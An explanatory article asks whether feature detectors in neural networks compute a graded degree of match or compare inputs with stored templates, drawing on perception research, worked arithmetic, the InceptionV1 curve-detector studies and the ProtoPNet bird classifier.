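# Do neural network features detect concepts by degree of match or by comparison with a template?

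## What it means for a unit to match a pattern

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a very large number of simple sums. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the numbers in those sums, adjusting them gradually until the outputs are right on a large set of examples. People who want to know how the finished network works therefore have to find out by experiment. They often find that a small part of the network produces a large number whenever the input has a property that a person could name, such as a curve in a picture, a topic in a text, or an emotion in a conversation. They call the property a feature and the part that tracks it a detector.

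The word "detector" doesn't specify what a unit computes. The unit might return a degree of match, a continuous number for how well the input fits a pattern. Or the network might store a template, a pattern of the same form as the input, and measure how close the input comes to it, much as a bank clerk compares the signature on a cheque with one on file. Possibly neither description fits. Both descriptions are older than today's networks and, like much of the vocabulary, come from the psychology and physiology of perception.

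### Units, layers and attention

A unit, which many papers call a neuron, is an element of a network that produces a single number. It multiplies each number in its input by a learned weight and adds up the products. The list of its weights is its weight vector. Most units also add a constant, called the bias, and pass the total through a fixed function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The result is the unit's activation for that input. For a ReLU unit with weights w, inputs x and bias b, the activation is ReLU(w·x + b), where w·x is the dot product, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + ….

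Units are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the raw input, such as the brightness of each pixel, and the next layer takes the first layer's activations. A unit deep in the network therefore has weights over other units' activations, so it responds to a pattern of activations, which need not look like a picture of anything. A layer's activations also form a vector, and a feature may correspond to a direction in the space of these vectors, which is a particular combination of units, even if no single unit represents it.

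A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a separate vector of activations for each token at each layer. Attention carries information from one token to another. For each token, the network computes a vector called a query, and it computes a vector called a key for each token that the first may draw on. The dot product of query and key gives a score. A function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one, and the token takes in a mixture of vectors computed from the other tokens, combined in those shares. Attention therefore compares vectors with one another, but it computes both the query and the key from the current text, and neither has to be a stored pattern.

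### Templates, features and prototypes

Template matching is the simplest account of recognition. It is a natural account for printed letters, since every "A" on a page comes from the same piece of type. A reading machine built this way first shifts and scales the unknown figure to a standard position and size. It then measures how much the figure overlaps each stored letter and picks the letter with the most overlap.

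Variation makes it hard to match figures to a template. Handwriting stretches and slants letters in ways that no single shift or change of scale undoes, and each method of standardising them has a weakness. For example, a machine that enlarges every figure until it touches a fixed frame will misplace a whole letter because of one speck of dirt beside it. Some categories, such as "drawings made of an even number of separate pieces", have no typical picture that could serve as a template.

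Feature analysis first breaks a figure into parts. An "A" is two slanting strokes and a crossbar, and a system that finds strokes and crossbars can recognise an "A" in many sizes and styles without a template for each. *Pandemonium* (Selfridge, 1959) is the best-known version of this idea. Oliver Selfridge, an early researcher in artificial intelligence, wanted a machine that could improve itself at recognition problems nobody can fully specify in advance, such as transcribing speech. He built the model from many simple processes, which he called demons, running in parallel, partly because nearly independent modules are easier to modify than a machine in which everything interacts at once.

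In the idealised version, each "cognitive demon" computes how similar the image is to its own pattern and shrieks louder the greater the similarity. This is template matching with a graded result. Selfridge then moved the computations that the cognitive demons shared down to a host of subdemons, which gave the model four levels. Data demons store the image and pass it on, computational demons work out features from it, cognitive demons weigh the features as evidence, and a decision demon picks the loudest shriek. A demonstration accompanying the Oxford University Press textbook *Sensation & Perception, 4e* likens the demons to nerve cells with varying degrees of activity, so one may be asleep while another is "moderately interested". Everything below the decision demon is a matter of degree, but the decision depends only on which shriek is loudest, regardless of the margin.

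Psychologists later tested the feature account by showing people letters too briefly or too faintly to read with confidence. As the account predicts, people mostly confused letters that share features, such as "P" and "R". But these two letters also overlap heavily as pictures, so a template matcher would confuse them too, which weakens the support for the feature account.

Like template matching, prototype matching compares the input with a stored pattern, but it doesn't require a close fit. The stored pattern is a prototype, an average or typical member of the category, and a new chair is recognized as a chair if it is similar enough to the typical one. These theories can be combined. For example, a system can extract features and then compare the resulting list with the list for a typical "R", counting agreements and disagreements.

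A slightly better version of that counting shows how similar the theories are to each other and to a network's unit. Suppose each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), and that the features vary independently among instances of the same letter. Let p be the share of "R"s that have a given feature, and give that feature the weight log(p/(1 − p)). A feature that 90% of "R"s have gets a weight of about 2.2, one that half of them have gets 0, and one that only 10% have gets about −2.2. The sum of the weights of the features present, plus a suitable constant, is the logarithm of the probability that an "R" would have exactly those features. This calculation has the form w·x + b, the same as a unit's before the ReLU. Its total is highest for the typical "R", which has every common feature and no rare one. But it peaks there only because each input is limited to 0 or 1. If inputs could take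 any value, the sum would keep rising past the typical case.

### How nerve cells became feature detectors

In the same decades physiologists were recording the electrical impulses of single nerve cells in animals. Mollon's textbook chapter *Neural Analysis* (1977) treated the "feature detector" that came out of this work as the latest form of an old doctrine, that what a person perceives depends on which nerve fibres are active. Horace Barlow had reported in 1953 that certain cells in the frog's retina respond especially to a small object moving within their receptive field, the area of the retina where stimulation can affect the cell. He noted that they could serve the frog well as "fly detectors". That name proved too narrow, because others found cells with these properties in the retinas of many vertebrates, including primates.

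The most influential recordings were those of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who began publishing on the cat's visual cortex in 1959. They sorted its neurons into types that differ in how they match a pattern. One type, the simple cell, has a bar-shaped field with separate regions where light excites it and where light inhibits it. An experimenter can map these regions with small flashing spots and then use the map to predict how the cell will respond to a stationary bar or edge, as with a weighted sum. The map corresponds to the weight vector, and the cell's preferred stimulus, the one that makes it respond most, is a bar positioned and angled to cover only the excitatory region.

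No such map can reproduce the responses of a complex cell. One that Hubel and Wiesel studied responded to a horizontal slit of light anywhere in a field three degrees of visual angle across, but not to a large rectangle of light covering the upper or lower half of the field. If the cell simply added up its inputs, a rectangle covering many positions where a slit excites it should excite it more than a single slit does.

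Hypercomplex cells respond less when a bar is too long. One responded best to a bar about three degrees long, and more weakly to a longer bar that reached past the excitatory part of its field, so its response did peak at a particular length. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that the cell receives excitation from one complex cell and inhibition from others whose fields lie at the ends of the first one's field. The peak would then come from subtracting inhibition from excitation, and the cell would not need a stored picture of a three-degree bar to compare with the input.

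Detection of movement shows even more plainly that a cell can detect something without comparing it with a template. By 1965, when Barlow and Levick published *The Mechanism of Directionally Selective Units in Rabbit's Retina*, physiologists had found cells selective for the direction of movement in the cortex of cats, the midbrain of frogs and pigeons, and the retinas of rabbits. In Barlow and Levick's model, as Mollon explains it, each patch of retina sends delayed inhibition sideways in one direction. The inhibition cancels the effect of an image moving in that direction, but arrives too late to cancel the effect of an image moving the other way. The evidence for inhibition is that a spot moving in the inhibited direction can produce less response than a stationary spot, which excitation alone could not explain.

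The closest thing to a stored picture came from an experiment on kittens. Hirsch and Spinelli raised kittens with goggles that let one eye see only three vertical bars and the other only three horizontal ones. When they later recorded from the visual cortex, they found a few cells whose receptive fields consisted of three parallel bars, with the size and layout of the array that one eye had seen. Experience had left something like a copy of the stimulus in these cells. But the copy was the receptive field itself, which determined how the cell responded to light, and the recordings showed no sign of a separate step in which the brain looked up the copy.

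The success of these recordings encouraged people to extrapolate that if simple cells feed complex cells and complex cells feed hypercomplex ones, perhaps the series ends in single cells for particular objects or people. Konorski called such a cell a gnostic unit, Barlow spoke in 1972 of cardinal cells, and the popular name was grandmother cell. Mollon was wary because some complex cells respond sooner than any simple cell in the same sample, which is hard to reconcile with simple cells being their only source of input. Later recordings have further qualified the view of cells as detectors. Mollon also cautioned that an experimenter can never rule out that an untried stimulus would produce an equal or stronger response. For example, Gross and colleagues had found a neuron in a monkey's temporal cortex that responded best to a silhouette of a monkey's hand, but Mollon observed that the silhouette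 looks much like the regular striped gratings that strongly excite cells in primary visual areas. Naming a unit in a network after the inputs that happen to activate it most carries the same risk.

Mollon's chapter also gives evidence about what the size of a neuron's response represents. After a person looks at a striped grating for a minute, a slightly finer grating looks finer than it is, and a slightly coarser one looks coarser. The distortion is greatest for gratings that differ from the first by half an octave to an octave (an octave is a doubling of the number of stripes per degree). This makes sense if many neurons have overlapping sensitivities to stripe width and later stages of processing rely on which of them are most active. Viewing the first grating makes the neurons that respond to it less responsive, so the peak of activity for the second moves away from them. Apparent contrast,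 however, fades during the viewing itself and drops most for gratings of the same stripe width as the first, which suggests that strength of firing carries contrast. If that is right, a single neuron's firing rate depends on both how well the stripes match its preferred width and how strong their contrast is, and the two can't be separated from that rate alone.

### Dot product, cosine and distance

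The same mixture appears in the arithmetic of a network's unit. Three common scores measure how well an input x matches a weight vector w. The first is the dot product, which is the sum of products given above. The other two use the length of a vector, written |x|, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The distance is the length of their difference, |x − w|, and is 0 only when they are identical.

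Take a unit with weight vector (2, 1, −1), and treat that vector as its pattern.

| Input | Dot product | Cosine | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, −1), the pattern itself | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| (4, 2, −2), the pattern doubled | 12 | 1 | 2.45 |
| (3, 0, 0) | 6 | 0.82 | 1.73 |
| (4, 0, 0) | 8 | 0.82 | 2.45 |

By dot product, a doubled copy of the pattern scores twice as high as the pattern itself, which one might accept as the same pattern at higher contrast. But (4, 0, 0) also scores higher than the pattern, even though only one of its three entries is nonzero. Distance, oddly, puts (3, 0, 0) closer to the pattern than the doubled copy is, and puts the doubled copy and an input of all zeros equally far away, at 2.45. Cosine ignores size, which is appropriate if size means contrast but not if size is part of what matters.

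With a ReLU and a bias, the activation is 0 until the dot product passes a threshold, then rises with the dot product without an upper limit. With no bias, the reversed pattern (−2, −1, 1) has a dot product of −6 and an activation of 0. With a bias of −5, the pattern itself gets an activation of 1, (4, 0, 0) gets 3, and the doubled copy gets 7.

All the same, dot product and distance are closely related. Multiply out the squared distance:

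|x − w|² = (x − w)·(x − w) = |x|² + |w|² − 2 w·x

For (3, 0, 0) this gives 9 + 6 − 12 = 3, the square of 1.73. If all the inputs have the same length, |x|² and |w|² are constant and only the dot product varies. Because it is subtracted, the input with the highest dot product is also the closest, and the two measures rank all the inputs the same way. The cosine gives the same ranking too, since it is then the dot product divided by a constant. Among inputs as long as the pattern, the pattern itself ranks first by every measure. Many language models roughly meet this condition in practice, because they rescale each token's vector to a standard length before passing it to a layer.

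When one input is compared with several templates, as in Selfridge's idealised model, |x|² is the same for every template. The nearest template is therefore the one with the highest value of w·x − |w|²/2, which is a weighted sum plus a bias. Suppose the input is (3, 0, 0) and the templates are (2, 1, −1) and (5, 0, 0). The dot products are 6 and 15, so the second template scores higher, even though the squared distances are 3 and 4 and the first is nearer. Subtracting half of each template's squared length from its dot product gives scores of 3 and 2.5, so the nearer template now scores higher. A layer of ordinary units with the right biases, followed by a rule that picks the highest total, therefore makes exactly the same decisions as a machine that measures the distance to every stored template and picks the nearest.

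Graded match and template comparison can overlap. A template comparison can return a graded number, and a set of weighted sums can perform a template comparison.

Several units together can also produce a peak, which a single unit cannot do. Let z be the dot product divided by 6, so that the pattern gives z = 1, and combine three units as ReLU(z) − 2·ReLU(z − 1) + ReLU(z − 2). The result rises from 0 to 1 as z goes from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0 at z = 2 and stays there. The pattern gets 1 and its doubled copy gets 0, much as a hypercomplex cell responds less to a bar that is too long. The peak is not unique to the pattern, though, because the input (3, 0, 0) also has z = 1 and gets the full response.

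### Three questions for any detector

The arithmetic of a single ReLU unit implies that its response keeps rising as the inputs it reads directly go beyond the pattern, instead of peaking at the pattern. Whether a response peaks can depend on which property an experimenter varies. If the experimenter rotates a bar in front of a simple cell, the response falls off on either side of the best angle, so the tuning curve, a plot of response against one property of the stimulus, has a peak. If the experimenter raises the contrast of the same bar, a weighted sum keeps rising. Anyone who claims that a detector is "tuned" to a pattern therefore has to say along which property, and how far past the pattern it was tested.

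It also matters whether the network stores a pattern separately and reads it, or has only weights. Explicit template comparison, in the strict sense, is a computation that reads a separately stored template and measures how near the input is to it. Weights can resemble a pattern, as the three-bar receptive fields did, even if nothing reads a stored template. Because biased sums and nearest templates are equivalent, two machines that compute differently can make the same decisions on every input. Outputs alone therefore cannot show whether a network compares its input with a template. To find out, one must examine the computation for a stored pattern that another operation takes as input.

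The remaining question is whether the rest of the network uses the degree of a unit's response or only whether the response is large. A unit's activation is always a number on a scale, but later stages may not use the differences in degree. Selfridge's decision demon discards everything except which shriek is loudest, and a later unit with a strongly negative bias does not respond to activations below some level. The most direct test is to change the activation by hand, first a little and then a lot, and see whether the output changes in proportion or only switches at a threshold.

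## Curve detectors in an image classifier

InceptionV1 is an image classifier that researchers at Google published in 2014. It assigns each photograph to one of a thousand categories. It is a convolutional network, which means it applies each unit, with the same weights, at every position on a grid laid over the image. A unit therefore produces a separate activation for each position in a photograph.

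In 2020 Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI published a study of ten units in InceptionV1 in the online journal Distill. The units are all in a layer called mixed3b, or 3b for short, and each responds to curved lines and edges at a different orientation. Most of the detailed experiments concern one unit, 3b:379. The study remains the fullest case for treating an activation as a degree of match, because the team tested the same few units in so many ways. However, InceptionV1 was already old when the study appeared, and researchers no longer favour analysing networks one unit at a time.

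*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that introduced the wider project, described a field split over whether networks have meaningful features. Some researchers took it for granted that they do, while others suspected that networks mostly use textures and patterns too subtle for people to notice, and that colleagues had misread the units they named after objects. Curves were a good test case because they are only slightly more complex than edges, which nearly everyone agreed that networks detect. Curves are also easy to draw, and the units that respond to them are only a few layers from the pixels, so researchers can trace the units' inputs all the way back. Training rewarded only correct categories, so nobody had trained these units to respond to curves.

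Cammarata and colleagues distinguished four things it can mean to say that a unit detects curves. Causality means that curves themselves, rather than something that tends to appear alongside them, raise the unit's activation. Generality means that the unit responds to curves with a wide range of radii, whatever their colour, brightness or texture. Purity means that the unit has no meaningful second function. Family means that the ten units respond to the same shape at different orientations and together cover the full circle.

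A unit that could only output 0 or 1 might satisfy all four claims, so none of them implies that the activation measures how good a curve is. The relevant evidence on degree of match is the size of the response, which the team recorded throughout.

### Images made to activate a unit

Feature visualization computes a preferred stimulus for a unit. It starts from random noise and changes the pixels in small steps that raise the unit's activation. For the curve units, the result was always a curve, even when the team added a term that rewarded images for differing from one another. The team took this as strong evidence that curves cause these units to activate, since every mark in the finished image is there because it raised the activation.

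However, the images that activate these units most do not show typical curves. The two sides of the curve have opposite hues, and a fringe of short lines, which the team called combing, sticks out at right angles to it. The team suggested several possible explanations for the fringe without favouring any. It may reflect objects such as wheels with spokes and clock faces with marks around the rim, the units may also help to detect fur, or the fringe may be a side effect of how the network builds curve units out of simpler ones.

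Later work has made feature visualizations look less trustworthy than they did in 2020. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built circuits that make the visualization procedure show arbitrary pictures, unrelated to how the network behaves on ordinary images. They also found that InceptionV1 processes the visualizations of its last-layer units along very different paths from natural images, and they proved that visualizations cannot reliably predict even simple facts about what a unit computes. The manipulation requires tampering with the network, and the last layer is far from 3b. Even so, these results weaken the case for inferring that curves are what activate a unit in photographs from a visualization, which shows only that a curve can activate it strongly. In an experiment that asked people which patch of an image mattered most to a unit, they did only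 slightly better with visualizations than with none.

The procedure also needs constraints to keep the image looking like a picture, and *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that constraints designed by hand can introduce biases of their own. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) raises a more direct problem for degree of match. It applies the technique to a model that predicts brain responses, looking for images that maximize the predicted response of the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces. Repeated runs all produced something face-like, but the clearest face was not the image with the highest predicted response. These images lie outside the natural range, where a higher predicted response doesn't reliably mean a better example. The paper recommends choosing a representative image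 by eye, but people will tend to choose the image they expected.

### What activates 3b:379 in photographs

The evidence from photographs doesn't depend on any of this. Cammarata and colleagues measured the unit's total before the ReLU across ImageNet, the labelled photographs used to train InceptionV1. The total averaged about −200 and was positive in only about 11% of cases. Among the positive responses, frequency fell exponentially with size, so each equal increase in size made a response rarer by the same factor.

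They then sampled images at different levels and looked at what was in them.

| Total before the ReLU | Typical images |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves much like the one in the feature visualization |
| Weakly positive | Curves that are too flat, misoriented or otherwise flawed |
| Near zero | Straight lines, images without arcs, some curves about 45 degrees off |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45 degrees off |

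This ordering is the best reason to read the activation as a degree of match, and it wasn't guaranteed. A unit can respond strongly to one thing and weakly to something unrelated, in which case a weak activation is poor evidence of how well the input fits. InceptionV1 has polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs, so a moderate activation might come from a poor match to a cat or a fair match to a car. For 3b:379, the weak responses came from inputs that nearly matched the curve it detects. The ordering continues below zero, but later layers don't receive that part because the ReLU sets negative values to 0. A curve facing the wrong way and a blank wall therefore both produce an output of 0.

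Different properties tend to occur together in photographs, so the images that activate a unit most may not show which property it responds to. For 3b:379, many of these images are of clocks, which also contain curves. The team therefore used attribution, which splits the unit's total into the contributions of individual units in the previous layer. Each contribution is the earlier unit's activation multiplied by its weight. The team traced the response to the curves in the images this way, which is better evidence than the photographs alone.

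Cammarata also labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. The team had drawn a fixed number of images from each band of activation 100 wide, so strong responses were well represented despite being rare. He used four labels:

- Curve: a curve oriented like the one in the feature visualization and crossing most of the image.
- Imperfect curve: a similar curve with a significant defect, such as being too flat or having an angle in the arc.
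- Unrelated: no curve.
- Opposing curve: a curve more than 45 degrees away in orientation.

The labels separated cleanly by activation, but many images that activated the unit had neither of the first two labels. Attributions revealed that many of these images contained subtle curves the labeller had missed. After labelling hundreds of curves, he had begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell faint curves from illusions. The team suggested that in such cases the unit detects curves better than a person does. That may be right, but the attributions are weaker evidence than the blind labels. Attribution shows which activity in the previous layer raised the total, and much of that layer's input to 3b:379 comes from simpler curve units. Attribution therefore tends to reveal something curve-like whenever the unit responds, whether or not a person would say the picture contains a curve.

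Sampling evenly across bands also hides how rare strong responses are. When the team weighted the labels by how often each level of activation occurs, strong responses became too rare to see on the graph, and most of the images labelled as curves had produced a weak response or none. This at first looks like a serious problem for the claim that the neuron detects curves.

It is also why the team didn't report the usual scores for a detector, precision (the share of its detections that are correct) and recall (the share of real curves that it detects). Recall would depend mostly on the labeller's error rate. To take invented numbers, suppose that strong responses occur at one position in 10,000 and 95% of them are curves, while the unit is silent at 89% of positions and the labeller marks 1% of those as curves. Leaving weak responses aside, the silent positions then hold about 94 times as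 many labelled curves as the strong responses do, and recall is about 1%. If nine in ten of the curve labels at silent positions were mistakes, true recall would be nearly 10%.

The team instead used each activation level's contribution to the unit's expected value, which is its average activation. A level's contribution is its size multiplied by how often it occurs, so an activation of zero contributes nothing and one activation of 600 contributes as much as six of 100. If the positive activations follow an exponential distribution, a share e^(−t) of them are larger than t times their average, and these supply (1 + t)e^(−t) of the expected value. Activations more than three times the average are therefore about 5% of the positive ones and supply about 20% of the expected value.

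By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of 3b:379's output. The team argues that the measure approximates how much each level of activation influences the rest of the network. That assumes later layers use activations in proportion to their size, which is plausible where they take weighted sums. But in some places the network keeps only the largest activation in a neighbourhood (max pooling), and there the measure understates the influence of strong responses. The remaining 45% comes from images in which the labeller saw no suitable curve. The team attributed this to labelling errors and to noisy images that activated the unit by mistake. Some of it is surely labelling error, but nobody knows how much, so the photographs are weaker evidence for purity than for a graded response.

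### Rotated photographs and drawn curves

To test whether the curve units form a family, the team took photographs that strongly activated one unit and rotated them. The unit's activation fell on either side of its best orientation, in a roughly bell-shaped tuning curve. As it fell, the activation of the unit with the next orientation rose. These results are hard to explain if each unit responds to its own mixture of textures, because there would then be no reason to expect the next unit to become active at the appropriate angle.

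Photographs aren't labeled with the radius and orientation of the curves in them, so the team also drew curves and varied both. The drawings that activated units most strongly raised activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above the dataset average, and had much the same orientation and curvature as the feature visualization. Tighter curves activated a unit over a wider range of orientations, because a tighter curve contains more orientations, up to a full circle, which contains all of them.

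Changing the colour of the curves, or filling them in, made little difference to the curve units' activations. A single weighted sum of pixel values would change with brightness, so the earlier layers must remove much of this effect. InceptionV1 includes a step that rescales activations relative to one another, which probably helps. A curve unit's activation therefore doesn't simply grow with the contrast of the picture, even though it is a weighted sum of its input activations.

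The units respond to curves with a wide range of radii, and partly to straight edges within a narrow band of orientations. They might therefore respond to any shape with the right slant, so the team tested them with angles made of two straight arms. On a plot, the activations formed two lines, each marking the cases where one arm lay along the tangent of the preferred curve. Activations were highest where the lines met, at the angle most like the curve. When the team rounded off the corner in stages, the strongest response rose at every stage and the space between the lines filled in. A single well-placed arm thus produces a much weaker response than a smooth arc. The experiment supports graded detection but does not rule out a template, because a system that measured an input's distance from a stored arc might also respond partly to an imperfect match.

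The same plots showed that the units are fragile. The plots contain thin wisps where a barely visible change in orientation or curvature moves the activation by several standard deviations. The team found this problem across many families of units, as early as the network's second layer. They had varied only two properties here, and they expected worse cases among the thousands of other ways an image can vary. The activation ranks inputs much as a person would when the differences are large, such as a clean arc against a flat or misoriented one, but it can fail badly over small differences, giving quite different scores to two curves that look identical.

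### Missing orientations

The combined tuning curves of the ten units leave two large gaps and some smaller ones in the circle of orientations. Cammarata and colleagues pointed out that 3b also has "double curve" units, which respond to curves in two very different orientations and help to fill the gaps. But a double curve unit's activation is harder to interpret, because a match with either curve could have produced it.

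In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) re-examined these units with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Each feature is a direction in the layer's activation space, so it can combine several units. For layer 3b, Gorton trained the autoencoder on the branch where earlier work had found most of the curve units, with eight times as many features as the branch has units. Some features closely matched the known curve units. Others filled several of the gaps by responding to drawn curves at orientations where no single unit did.

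The double-curve unit 3b:359 split mainly into two ordinary curve features and another double-curve feature, which Gorton suspected was a failure of the method. Raising the penalty that forces the autoencoder to use few features weakened the double feature and strengthened the two single ones, as expected if that suspicion was right. Gorton calls the work a very early report and offers examples instead of a systematic survey. A later experiment on the whole layer also showed that many features spread across branches, so training on one branch misses some. Still, the results change where one should look for a degree of match, because unit 3b:359 mixes two matches that the features separate, although unit 3b:379 does nearly as well as a feature.

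A second study, Gorton's *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024), tested the family claim without picking out curves in advance. Gorton trained a kind of autoencoder to take the activations for an ordinary image and predict the activations for 32 versions of it, made up of 16 rotations and the same 16 mirrored. The resulting features formed clusters that largely matched the families earlier researchers had proposed by hand. The curve features repeated only after a full turn, while a line feature repeated after half a turn. Half a turn leaves a line unchanged but makes an arc bend the other way, so the curve features respond to the direction of the bend as well as the slant of the line.

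Gorton also mentions evidence that the curve features form a manifold, a curve or surface in activation space along which a quantity varies continuously. The interpretability company Goodfire writes in *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* that no single feature covers a whole curved manifold, but a group of features can reconstruct it. If orientation works like this in 3b, one activation measures how well the input matches one arc, and it takes several activations to work out which way a curve faces.

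### How the weights produce the response

None of these experiments settles whether the network compares its input with a stored curve. Answering that requires looking at the weights. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Curve Circuits*, tracing the units back towards the pixels. The earliest layers contain Gabor filters, units that respond to edges or stripes at one orientation. Later units combine these into lines, and then lines into small curves. The third layer has units for several nested arcs and for lines with combing. Layer 3a, just before 3b, has curve units much like those in 3b, but they still respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way. The team called these weak responses echoes, and they are gone in 3b.

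A 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each neighbouring position, connects a curve unit in 3a to one in 3b. Olah and colleagues found that when the two units have similar orientations, the positive weights lie in the shape of the curve itself, surrounded by small negative weights or zeros. When the orientations are opposed, the weights along the curve are negative. At each point along an arc, a 3b unit therefore adds the response to a small curve with a similar orientation and subtracts the response to one with the opposed orientation. This subtraction would explain why the echoes disappear.

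A simplified unit shows how this produces graded responses. It has five positions along an arc, each with a weight of 1 for a matching early curve and −1 for an opposing one, and a bias of −2. If the matching early curve units respond with 1 at all five positions, the activation is 5 − 2 = 3. With one piece of the arc missing it is 2, and with two pieces missing it is 1. A complete opposing arc gives −7, which the ReLU turns into 0. Flat, misoriented and interrupted curves likewise produce weak activations because they supply only part of the sum.

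The strongest check on this account is a network that one of the researchers built by hand. He set all of its roughly 50,000 weights from his understanding of the method, without copying the trained ones. In *Curve Circuits*, the handmade units approximate the trained ones on drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations. They work less well with colour and texture, so the account leaves out part of what InceptionV1 does. Olah and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't understand the role of many smaller weights, and their diagrams omit one intermediate ReLU. But the reconstruction shows that weighted sums and ReLUs are enough to produce graded curve detection.

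Olah and colleagues also found curve units in three other image classifiers, although they call this evidence anecdotal. Curves might have been an unusually easy case. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, a companion article, used the same methods on a feature that nobody had predicted. It describes fifteen units in layer 3a that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other, which helps find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background.

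The weights therefore contain a curve that anyone can recognise by looking at the right grid. The grid's entries multiply the activations of earlier units, and a 3b unit has a separate grid for each unit that feeds it, so the curve is not a picture in pixels. No other part of the network compares the input with the grid to measure the distance between them. In the simplified unit above, doubling the early activations raises the output for a complete arc from 3 to 8, which a measure of distance would not do.

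The next layer takes weighted sums of the curve units' activations to build units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes, so several curve units can contribute at once, each by its own amount. Nothing picks the curve unit with the highest total, a step that would make even a set of weighted sums act as a nearest-template matcher. The degree of match therefore reaches the next layer, though this doesn't show how much the final category depends on it.

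## A classifier built to compare images with stored examples

InceptionV1's curve units work without a stored curve that another operation reads. Some classifiers do have such a store, and the best known is the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018; presented at NeurIPS 2019) introduced it to identify birds roughly as a birdwatcher would explain an identification, by pointing out that this head looks like the head of a known species. Researchers have since modified ProtoPNet many times and now use the original mostly as a baseline, but it is still the plainest example of explicit template comparison in an image classifier.

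Chen and colleagues designed ProtoPNet to use its stored examples when it classifies an image, because they wanted explanations to be part of how the network reaches a decision. With an ordinary network, a researcher can collect the photographs that most activate a unit and call them its prototypes, but the network never uses those photographs when it classifies a new one.

### From photograph to vote

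Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on CUB-200-2011, a standard collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The first part of the network is an ordinary convolutional network, pretrained on ImageNet, with two small layers added. It turns a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid with a vector of activations at each position. The team calls each vector a patch because it corresponds roughly to one region of the photograph.

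The network also holds 2,000 prototypes, ten for each species. A prototype is a vector of the same length as a patch, so it has the same form as the activations it is compared with, though not the form of a picture. For each prototype, the network goes through four steps:

1. It computes the squared distance from the prototype to each of the 49 patches.
2. It converts each squared distance into a similarity, which is high when the distance is small.
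3. It keeps the highest of the 49 similarities and discards the rest.
4. It multiplies that similarity by a weight for each species and adds the product to the species' total.

The classifier chooses the species with the highest total. In one of the team's examples, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.499 against a stored image of that species' head and 4.392 against a stored image of a wing, and both scores counted towards the correct answer.

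The weights start at 1 for a prototype's own species and −0.5 for every other. At the end of training, the team adjusts them again, with a penalty that pushes the negative weights towards zero. The penalty is meant to keep the network from classifying a bird as one species merely because it doesn't look like another.

The vote uses the degree of each match. With a weight of 1, raising a similarity by 2 raises the species' total by 2, however good the match was to begin with. Differences in degree are lost only at step 3, where a second good match elsewhere in the photograph adds nothing, and in the final choice of a species.

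### A score that peaks at the template

The formula for similarity is log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where d² is the squared distance and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With ε = 0.0001 and natural logarithms, it gives these scores:

| Squared distance | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.21 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 0.1 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.10 |

The score is highest when the patch is identical to the prototype, and it falls continuously as the patch moves away in any direction. Take the pattern (2, 1, −1) from the earlier arithmetic as the prototype. The pattern scores 9.21, while its doubled copy, at a squared distance of 6, scores only 0.15. By dot product, the doubled copy scored twice as high as the pattern.

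Weighted sums with the right biases can find the template nearest to one input. But ProtoPNet also searches 49 patches for the one nearest to a single prototype, and weighted sums could not simply replace the distance calculation in that search. The squared distance depends partly on each patch's own squared length, which can differ between patches and which an ordinary unit doesn't compute.

The logarithm makes the score more sensitive to distance when a patch is close to the prototype. Moving a patch from a squared distance of 10 to 1 adds about 0.6 to its score, while moving it from 0.01 to 0 adds 4.6. If ε was 0.0001 in the woodpecker example, the head's squared distance was about 0.0014 and the wing's was about 0.012, nearly nine times as large, yet the wing's score was only a third lower. The scores rank patches by closeness to a prototype, but a score twice as high doesn't mean a patch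 is twice as close.

### Replacing each prototype with a training patch

In the first stage of training, the prototypes are numbers that the training procedure adjusts along with the convolutional layers. The procedure rewards the network for giving each photograph at least one patch close to a prototype of its own species, and for keeping all its patches far from the prototypes of other species. After this stage, a prototype need not equal the activations from any real photograph.

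The projection step provides that guarantee by replacing each prototype with the nearest patch from all the training photographs of the same species. The prototype is then an exact copy of the activations that one region of a known photograph produced. To show it to a user, the team finds where that photograph matches the prototype most strongly and cuts out the smallest rectangle containing the top 5% of the match map.

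Overwriting 2,000 vectors could change the classifier's predictions, so Chen and colleagues proved a theorem about when it doesn't. If the prototypes move only a little relative to their distance from the photograph's patches, and some further conditions hold, a correct prediction stays the same when the winning species leads by at least 2m·log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)). Here m is the number of prototypes per species, and δ, between 0 and 1, sets how far they may move. The guarantee covers only confident predictions, because with ten prototypes per species the required margin is always at least 13.9, more than a perfect match with one prototype can contribute at a weight of 1.

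The network was already comparing patches with templates before the projection, because it measured their distances to stored vectors. The projection gives each template a known source that a person can look at.

### Accuracy on birds, then and now

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with the same convolutional networks trained without prototypes, using photographs cropped to the bird. The prototypes lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points, from 81.5% to 78.0% with ResNet-152. They raised accuracy with two older networks, in one case from 75.1% to 78.0%. Adding the totals from several ProtoPNets brought accuracy to 84.8%, close to the best classifiers of the time.

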